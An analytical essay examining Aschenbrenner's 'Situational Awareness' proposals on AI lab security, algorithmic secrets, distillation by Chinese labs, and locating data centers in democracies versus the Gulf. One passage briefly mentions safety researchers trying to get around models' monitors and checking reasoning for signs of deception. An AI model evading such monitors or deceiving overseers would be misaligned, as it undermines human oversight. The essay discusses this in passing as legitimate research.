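Three years of algorithmic secrets would be worth about a 32-fold increase in computing power, and four years a 100-fold increase. He guesses that American chip export controls triple computing costs for Chinese labs, a disadvantage about equal to lacking one year of better algorithms.

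But *T* is how long a method stays secret. If Chinese labs work out every advance six months after American labs do, *T* stays at half a year and the advantage stays at 1.8, no matter how long the American labs keep inventing.

| Time until the rival has the method | 0.5 OOM a year (the series) | 1 OOM a year (Epoch AI's best guess) | 5 OOMs a year (intelligence explosion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 18 |
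| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 320 |
| 1 year | 3.2 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 3 years | 32 | 1,000 | No estimate |

At the pace of algorithmic progress given in "Situational Awareness", a secret has to last two years to be worth even a tenfold larger cluster. In an intelligence explosion, about ten weeks would be enough, and a rival without automated researchers would probably need far longer to catch up. The case for guarding algorithms above all else therefore depends on an intelligence explosion happening, as does much of the rest of Aschenbrenner's program.

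A stolen method may also be less useful to the thief than to the inventor. Researchers had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain for very small training runs at perhaps 20 times, because some of the most important improvements help only at large scale. This does little to protect against China, whose best labs also train at large scale. Epoch AI adds that most of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than algorithms. A good data set is easier to secure than an idea because it is a file.

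Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested the value of secrets more directly in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They separated the effects of computing power, field-wide progress and company-specific advantages in 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 (MIT FutureTech, *3 Questions*, 2026). Computing power accounted for most of the progress at the frontier, and the other two contributed only modestly. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* likewise doubts that AI companies have much secret sauce, because models with public weights are not far behind.

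However, Mertens and his coauthors left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Aschenbrenner cared most about that kind of advance, because he thought labs would need one to get past the shortage of training text. The value of such a secret can't be measured in chips, because a bigger cluster would not help a lab that lacked it.

### The prediction of a leak

Aschenbrenner expected "key AGI breakthroughs" to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a deadline that fell between June 2025 and June 2026. He meant breakthroughs in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), self-play and synthetic data.

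OpenAI released o1, the first successful reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more time to think, but it did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which performed at a similar level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 130 days. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method in a paper. It gave the model math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, let it make many attempts at each, and rewarded the correct ones.

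Aschenbrenner was therefore right that China would get the breakthrough, but it did so about five months before his window opened. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek got it from a spy or a careless engineer, and there is a more ordinary explanation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something can be done, others put their effort into it. Several labs followed o1 within months, some with much less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information.

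If OpenAI's announcement was the leak, security clearances and guarded rooms would not have prevented it, because the company was selling the product. If there was also a theft, outsiders would probably not know. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed in 2024 that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. Nobody has proved or disproved this. The prediction was right about what China would have, but its account of how China would get it remains unconfirmed.

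### Theft

The best-documented theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. He took thousands of pages this way.

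A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He upheld the trade secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1, he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s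 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Aschenbrenner calls the Ding case "probably just the tip of the iceberg". The case supports his low opinion of lab security, since an unskilled thief took files from what was probably the best-protected lab, but it is poor evidence for the rest of his claim. Ding took information about chips and the software that runs Google's data centers, not training methods of the kind Aschenbrenner worries about. He also took it before the essays appeared, and the court did not find that he was working for the Chinese government. However, the thieves who get caught tend to be the clumsy ones, and more skilled thieves may have gone undetected. Ding drew attention to himself by promptly starting a company in China, which a professional would not have done.

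A professional might not need files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels from weights to methods and lists 44 ways a method can leak. The experts consulted for it considered the routes that rely on people highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the best intelligence services. Some of these routes involve no crime, such as an employee revealing too much at a party or in the slides for a conference talk.

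### Changing jobs

Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model and offered them very senior jobs. He warned that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to hire someone who already knew the secrets, and so would not have to ask the new employee to steal anything.

So far, researchers seem to be drawn mostly to American labs rather than Chinese ones. By Epoch AI's figures, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But researchers also leave the richest labs for poorer ones and take what they know with them.

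Aschenbrenner thinks labs could keep their methods secret as trading firms such as Jane Street do, even though an hour's conversation could give away a trading firm's whole business. He estimates that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, although thousands had access in 2024. The comparison makes secrecy look easier than it is in either industry. Many trading firms pay departing staff to sit idle for a year or more, while California, where most of the leading labs are, does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Jane Street itself sued a rival in 2024, claiming that two former traders had taken a valuable strategy with them.

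Harsh security could drive scientists to take their knowledge to China. In 1950, officials revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they suspected him of Communist ties. After five years under surveillance, he left for China, where he led the missile program. A rule that excluded every Chinese national from the core teams would create the same risk with many more people.

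### Distillation

The remaining route is *distillation*, in which a developer uses ordinary access to a strong model to ask it a great many questions, then trains a weaker model on the answers. The developer never sees the strong model's weights or the lab's methods, but gets part of what they produced. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into another model, and that the Chinese lab MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

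On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through distillation, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used a gray market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around the ban on Chinese customers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

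The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. R1 came out in January 2025, and DeepSeek updated both of its models during that year. Those updates might explain some of the other entries, but not these two, which came out after the period the agencies give.

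China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the charges. Chen and Li (2026) complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, that the agencies had offered no evidence. The ministry itself had offered little evidence in July when it said that many American companies distill Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

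Chinese developers distill American models, and some have published papers about it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train a model from Alibaba. People disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

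The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next breakthrough. Epoch AI says a distilled model may do well on the tests its makers had in mind but worse elsewhere, and that a lab needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason across many kinds of task. It loosely estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a lab needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

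Guards and clearances don't limit what outsiders can learn by using the model. A lab can watch for suspicious accounts, but the only sure defense is to withhold the model from customers, whose payments fund the next computing cluster.

### The gap in late 2026

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Best model with public weights (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) against the best American models on sale | 93 days |
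| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best models with public weights against the best closed ones | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on tests whose questions are public | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on tests whose questions are secret | 8–10 months |
| Dario Amodei, May 2026 | China against the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities | 6–12 months |

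Raschka put the gap at only 64 days on November 4, the day Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Epoch AI uses a broader index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, suggests that public tests make trailing models look better than they are, perhaps because developers train with those questions in mind. Amodei's estimate comes from Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and he runs a company that competes with the Chinese labs. All of these figures except Amodei's leave out unreleased models, so the gap between the labs' internal models could be larger.

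Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but they are only months ahead. The lead could be shorter because the secrets leaked, because Chinese researchers worked out the methods themselves, or because the methods were never worth much.

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to infer much from the size of the gap. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI together, according to Epoch AI. At the pace given in "Situational Awareness", a tenfold increase in effective compute each year, a lab with a tenth of the computing power should be a year behind. If Chinese labs are really four months behind, they trail by a factor of only 2.2 in effective compute, so something else makes up the remaining factor of four or five. Distillation could account for all of it, on Epoch AI's estimate. So could stolen methods,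 good engineering, or chips missing from the spending figures. Moonshot, which makes the best Chinese model, may also simply have more computing power than MiniMax and Z.AI.

Telling the causes apart would take a different kind of evidence. One example is an unpublished American method appearing in Chinese code. Another is a Chinese model with an ability that no American company had yet released, which would at least rule out distillation.

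### Ninety percent of the speed

People in the labs object that strict security would slow them down. Aschenbrenner answers that a lab that alone accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to its competitors, but if all the labs accept it, the United States keeps 90% of its speed as an advantage over China. He argues that without security the country keeps no advantage, because China instantly gets everything.

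His comparison assumes that a rival who can't steal stands still. Suppose instead that the rival makes progress by itself at a rate *r*, measured as a fraction of full American speed, and that security reduces the American rate to *s*. With perfect secrecy, the American lead in algorithms then grows each year by

0.5 × (*s* − *r*) OOMs

With *s* at 0.9, this gives:

| Rival's own pace | American lead after three years of perfect secrecy |
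|---|---|
| 0% | 22 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 80% | 1.4 times |
| 90% | None |
| 100% | The rival leads by 1.4 times |

If security slows American research by 10%, the reply holds only while the rival rediscovers methods at less than 90% of America's full speed. Above that speed, the slowdown would let the rival take the lead without stealing anything. If security halved the speed of research, the limit would be 50%.

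A rival that needs to see an American product before it knows what to look for can never overtake the United States. Against such a follower, a 10% slowdown is worthwhile if it lengthens the rival's delay by more than a ninth, for example from six months to six months and three weeks. China looks more like a follower than an equal inventor. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models, though DeepSeek has also made notable inventions. So Aschenbrenner's reply still holds against a follower, but the gain is smaller than he had in mind, at a few weeks or months of lead. The slowdown would also leave American algorithms 22 times better after three years instead of 32.

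The 10% is also only his illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two of their five levels would burden a lab very little, and that a lab could adopt the third and still be recognizable as a company. The top two would change how people work, with sealed compartments, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect protecting secrets to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a lab can lock a file in one place but researchers need to talk to each other. The less burdensome levels easily pass the test above, but the more burdensome ones may not, because they do nothing to stop distillation and little to stop rediscovery.

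### Fewer people to find the mistakes

Strict security also hinders safety research. Much of the practical work on controlling AI involves testing how the newest model behaves and trying to get around its monitors. Researchers need broad access for this, and strict security takes it away. It may delay them more than the people making models stronger, who can at least plan a training run around fixed procedures.

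Researchers outside the labs would lose more. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning partly so that competitors couldn't train on it, but this also stopped independent researchers from reading it for signs of deception. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers to users suspected of distillation, which means training another model on those answers. Someone testing a model for dangerous behavior can look like a distiller, because she also sends thousands of odd questions from a new account, and she might unknowingly publish findings based on altered answers.

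Even governments can be denied access to AI models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release, according to Chen and Li. British officials feared that American companies were going along with their own government's protectionism. The secrecy Aschenbrenner asks for is somewhat different, but a project that treated every model as a defense secret would also have to decide each time whether to let a government like Britain's test it.

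A lab could publish its safety methods and keep only its efficient training methods secret, but the two are not always easy to separate. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and later made ChatGPT possible.

### Would secure labs race harder?

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each improvement in security increases the incentive to race to AGI, which Aschenbrenner doesn't consider. Nobody would gain much by paying to train a model that anyone could steal. But if theft were impossible, the first country or company to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a huge incentive to invest and race.

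The author admits to being confused that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion when several governments could presumably steal whatever it built. The likely explanation is that a stolen model loses its value within months, and the thief still needs chips to run it and customers to pay for it. Investors can earn a return despite theft, so better security probably changes their incentives less than the author suggests.

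The argument is stronger for governments. A state that expects to copy its rival's work cheaply can accept staying behind. If the United States prevented such copying, China would have more reason to expand its own effort or sabotage the American one. Security would then protect the American lead but also intensify the race. The author also concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who mainly fears misuse.

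### Szilard, Fermi and the graphite

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for secrecy is Enrico Fermi's unpublished measurement of graphite. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them, and in the fall of 1940 Fermi found that graphite would work. Leo Szilard begged him to keep the result secret. Fermi thought the idea absurd and lost his temper, but reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no American figure to check his result against, and they turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, says this mistake "ultimately doomed" their bomb project.

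Some historians doubt that so much depended on it. Mark Walker, who studied the German project's records, points out that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, correctly told the army that impurities such as boron had spoiled the result. Officials decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much, while Norway already had a plant producing heavy water, which also works well as a moderator. The larger reason Germany had no bomb is that its army concluded in early 1942 that one could not be built in time to affect the war, and kept the work small while the Americans built factories.

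Even in Aschenbrenner's account, secrecy worked because it left a mistake uncorrected. It would also leave a mistake in an American lab's safety research uncorrected. Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

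## Keeping the largest data centers in democratic countries

Guards, air gaps and vetting keep intruders out of a data center but offer little protection from the host country's government, which commands the police and the army and may also own the power company. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the clusters that will train and run AGI to be in the United States or close democratic allies. When he published "Situational Awareness" in 2024, Gulf monarchies were offering AI companies plentiful power and enormous sites, and he feared that slow American permits would drive the companies to accept these offers.

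### What an autocratic host could do

Aschenbrenner names three dangers in Situational Awareness: theft, seizure and leverage.

Stealing a model's weights is easier for someone who can get into the data center. A host government can let in a visitor with equipment that picks up the signals leaking from a working computer. Aschenbrenner worries that weights kept in the Gulf might then end up in China. Using Gulf data centers only to run models for customers would not avoid this risk, because those clusters need the weights too.

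Seizure would come later, when the race became intense and a ruler sent soldiers to take the data center and build AGI for himself. Similarly, the United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighter planes under the Shah, and after the 1979 revolution a hostile government flew them for decades, though it struggled to find spare parts. AI chips would lose their value much faster than the planes did. If the largest clusters keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, a captured cluster that was once the world's largest would be a tenth the size of the leader after two years. In an intelligence explosion, however, a few months of use might be enough. The owner might manage to erase the weights before the soldiers arrived, but the host could load a model with public weights instead, and the best of those are only about three months behind the leading models.

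A ruler with these options has leverage even if he never uses them. Aschenbrenner compares the danger to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make the same comparison in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They think a country or bloc that could credibly take even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing offline could do real harm, as OPEC members can with oil.

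Hosting data centers would give American allies leverage too, and this point has been used to persuade them to host. A democracy in a trade dispute with Washington could threaten to cut off a cluster just as an autocracy could. The United States would also have leverage over the host, which would need American chips and frequent updates to the models. Leverage is therefore mostly a reason to build at home rather than abroad, while the risks of theft and seizure are stronger reasons to prefer a democratic host to an autocratic one.

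### Uranium and warheads

Aschenbrenner is less worried about chip factories being abroad. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the AGI data center abroad to building and storing the nuclear weapons there. American chip factories have been slow and expensive to build, so he would put the data centers in the United States and rely more on Japan and South Korea for the factories.

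The uranium comparison works well for theft and seizure, because a chip factory contains no model weights and a government that seized one could not run it for long without foreign machines and parts. It works less well for leverage. Many countries mine uranium, which can be stored for decades, but Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. If its factories stopped, existing clusters would keep running, but American labs would lose half an order of magnitude of growth in compute for each year without new chips.

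Storing weapons abroad is also less unusual than the analogy suggests. The United States has kept nuclear bombs in allied countries since the 1950s, under American guard and with electronic locks. One of those countries is Turkey. During the failed coup there in July 2016, the authorities cut off power to the base believed to hold the bombs and arrested its Turkish commander, but the bombs stayed safe. However, a data center can't be protected by the kind of lock that makes a stolen bomb useless, because it has to be unlocked to do any work. Hosting one abroad may therefore be riskier than the analogy implies.

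### Can American gas power 100 gigawatts?

To host the largest clusters, democratic countries need enough electricity to run them. The cluster Aschenbrenner projects for 2030 would alone need 100 gigawatts (GW), which he proposes to generate from natural gas.

By his figures, the Marcellus and Utica gas fields around Pennsylvania produce 36 billion cubic feet a day. That could supply just under 150 GW with ordinary generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also make use of the waste heat. The gas already has buyers, so a new cluster would need new wells, each producing about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. If *G* is the number of gigawatts that the fields' whole output could supply, then

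new wells for 100 GW = 36 × (100 ÷ *G*) ÷ 0.01

Situational Awareness estimates about 1,200 wells, but its own figures give a higher number. The table also uses a third conversion rate, 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot, from one of its notes. Aschenbrenner assumes 40 drilling rigs that each complete three wells a month.

| Assumption | Gas needed, billion cubic feet a day | New wells | Time with 40 rigs |
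|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's stated total | 12 | 1,200 | 10 months |
| Combined-cycle plants | 14.4 | 1,440 | 12 months |
| 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot | 18.5 | 1,850 | 15 months |
| Ordinary generators | 24 | 2,400 | 20 months |

Aschenbrenner makes a bigger mistake about sustaining the gas supply. Each well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, and he concludes that two new wells a month would replace what the cluster burned. But the cluster would burn between 430 and 720 billion cubic feet a month, which would take 22 to 36 new wells to replace. Drilling that many would require 7 to 12 rigs, while he expected one to be enough. Shale wells also produce the most in their first years, so drillers would have to work even faster at the start.

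Neither mistake defeats his argument. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019 and 40 when he wrote, so the region has recently managed the extra drilling he asks for. The drilling would take one to two years instead of ten months. He is right that the country has enough gas, and the harder problem is turning it into electricity where it is needed.

### What holds up construction

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that generators and turbines would be harder to get than gas. He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion and that a combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build. By June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the wait for a large turbine alone was two to three years or more. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, had sold out through 2028. Many companies avoid the wait for grid power by generating electricity on site. Elon Musk's xAI runs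 its Colossus data center in Tennessee with about 460 megawatts (MW) of gas turbines. On-site generation works for hundreds of megawatts but becomes difficult for several gigawatts, so most operators treat it as a stopgap until the grid can supply them.

Connecting a new power source to the American grid has become slow. In 2024 the median project waited 30 months for approval and took another 35 to start operating, more than five years in all. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Texas is faster, at two to three years, because it lets power plants connect before all transmission upgrades are complete and tells them to cut their output when the lines are overloaded.

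Aschenbrenner calls the barriers to building data centers in the United States "entirely self-made" and blames climate commitments, permits and environmental reviews. The difference in permitting between Texas and other states supports him. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying. But turbines and transformers are also scarce, and manufacturers will take years to expand even if environmental laws are repealed.

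Local opposition is self-made only in the sense that voters are responsible for it. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium. Days after the November 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) describes this promise as a compact with local communities. Aschenbrenner wants the federal government to override state utility rules and use its powers to get land. That might work, but voters who lose a fight over a local power line can elect people who will stop the next one. Emirati officials don't face this risk when they order the state power company to serve a data center.

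A less confrontational approach is to create special compute zones, where the government settles permits and power before any company applies. Britain promises its AI Growth Zones discounted electricity, faster planning decisions, and grid connections up to five years sooner. France has cleared the land permits for twelve sites. In the United States, the Energy Department chose four of its own properties in July 2025, including Oak Ridge. Zones can't shorten the wait for turbines, but a government could require strong security from companies in return for a place in a zone.

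### The deals with the Gulf

Aschenbrenner wanted clusters kept out of autocracies, but American policy moved the other way. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and gave the closest allies the easiest access to AI chips. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would drop the rule. On May 15, Trump attended the unveiling of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest such project outside the United States.

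G42, an AI company controlled by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), leads the project. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to end its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, cites a think tank report that the UAE had already cut all such ties in 2023, in which case it had few such ties left to end in 2025.

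At first American companies needed a license for each large shipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 it went much further. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the following buyers no longer need a license for advanced AI chips in the UAE:

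- the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again. The rule doesn't define what becoming American would involve, and UAE police would still patrol the data center if the companies changed their legal home.

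The rule's conditions mainly address the risk that chips will be diverted elsewhere. The department considers whether a buyer can comply with export law and has complied before, and an American export control officer in the UAE watches for illegal resale. This helps keep chips from China, but the rule sets no standard for protecting model weights inside a data center. It also does nothing to prevent the seizure of a cluster, and the UAE's armed forces would have less need to seize one now that they can buy the chips themselves.

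Much less of the campus exists than the announcements suggest. The first 200 MW was due in 2026, about a fifth of the power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the campus, but by mid-September it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted on the web forum Free Republic (BenLurkin (2026), in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*). But in early November OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Aschenbrenner's rule about location does not address the influence a large investor can have over a lab without hosting any of its computers.

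The fear that AGI would be trained in the Gulf has not come true so far. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in 2025, so most of the largest clusters are already in a democratic country, as "Situational Awareness" recommended.

### The Iranian strikes

In early March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby. The Associated Press reported that the strikes damaged the buildings, cut the power and started fires, and that putting out the fires caused water damage (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The sites' fences, cameras and guards were meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

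After the Iranian strikes, Amazon announced in September that it could not recover data held only in one of its three groups of data centers in the UAE, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has also attacked.

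The strikes show that a host's enemies may destroy the cluster, a fourth risk alongside theft, seizure and leverage by the host. The UAE's data centers became targets partly because of its close ties to the United States. This risk depends on geography, not on the form of government. Israel is a democracy within range of the same missiles, and South Korea, where Aschenbrenner would like to see chip factories, is within range of North Korea's. A data center in Texas could also be attacked, but few governments would risk an attack on American soil.

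Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, defends the region's prospects with figures on missile defense. Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and only about 7% of the missiles and 5% of the drones hit anything. He concludes that it is quite feasible to defend data centers. The figures look less comforting for a single large building that can't move. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* drones does is

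1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 64% for 20 drones and 95% for 60, and Iran fired thousands. One drone would not destroy a gigawatt campus, but Amazon's experience shows that a few can cause months of disruption. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down drone damage.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus and would probably spread most of it across the country. The UAE was also considering air defenses, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned. Spreading out the data centers would make them harder to destroy, but training one model on all of them would also be harder, and every site with a copy of the weights would need its own protection against theft.

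### The case for building in the Gulf

Soliman argues that the war has not changed what the Gulf has to offer, namely money, energy and a good location.

He says no other kind of investor will pay $30–50 billion for a gigawatt of computing. But the largest American technology companies were expected to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026, and Norway's state fund is twice as big as Saudi Arabia's. The UAE's promise to invest in American data centers also shows that the United States can accept Gulf money without agreeing to build in the Gulf.

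Cheap power is not a strong reason to move abroad, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that electricity costs an American AI data center less than 10% of its revenue. The Gulf also generates too little electricity for Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster. That 100 GW cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours running all year, while the Gulf countries together produced just over 800 in 2023. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that even the 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's present demand.

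The best argument for building data centers in the Gulf is location. Data takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the American East Coast. This matters to customers who need quick answers, but hardly at all for training. A company could therefore serve the region from the Gulf with older models and keep its newest weights at home. It would lose some revenue, but this would address most of Aschenbrenner's concerns about theft.

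Supporters also say the deals keep the region away from Chinese technology. The UAE's ambassador said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech". If Washington had refused to sell, the UAE might have turned to Huawei, but it would have had trouble getting enough chips because China makes too few for its own companies. The threat to buy Chinese is therefore weak for now but could become serious if Chinese production grows. That gives the United States some reason to make the Gulf a customer early.

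### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy think the United States should work with the Gulf but not rely on it, and should organize a wider group of democracies. The group would be a loose network rather than a treaty organization. Its members would approve each other's investments faster, work together on minerals and safety research, and get preferential access to chips. Canada would contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe would contribute wind power and a cool climate, and Australia would contribute solar power. The United States generates far less electricity than China, but together with its main allies and India it generates much more.

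To find out what attracts builders, they modeled the same 100 MW data center in ten countries. For each country they estimated the costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, added a value for the years after that, and discounted future money by about 6% a year. In their model, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion. A year's delay lowers that by about $550 million, compared with $441 million if the site's electricity price doubles and $338 million if it loses typical state tax breaks. They conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend money on subsidies.

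Moving every payment back by a year at a 6% discount rate reduces the total by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, which is almost exactly the reported loss, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The model omits Aschenbrenner's main concern, that a lab with a late cluster falls behind in research, so a leading lab probably loses more from delay than the reported figure.

They estimate how long a typical project takes from approval until its first chips are running. Applied to a project approved in January 2027, their figures give:

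| Country | Months to first operation | First chips running |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, before the war | 22 | November 2028 |
| United States | 24 | January 2029 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | November 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 | May 2030 |
| Germany | 42 | July 2030 |

None of these projects would be ready by 2027, Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, and the German one would barely be ready by 2030, his date for superintelligence. If his dates are right, the first AGI will run on clusters that companies have already begun to build, most of them in the United States. The coalition makes more sense if AI develops more slowly, or as a way to supply the huge number of customers that would follow the first AGI.

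In the model, the UAE beats the United States by 3.5%, mainly because it builds faster. If the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10% and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment, the UAE falls 1.7% behind. With a one-year delay, 20% higher building costs and a 1% premium, it drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind. Even the second scenario may be too optimistic, because one estimate made after the fighting began put war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If premiums stayed at 5%, companies would have a commercial reason to keep the largest data centers in democracies, which Aschenbrenner wants for security reasons. A year's delay in the United States would also drop it from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

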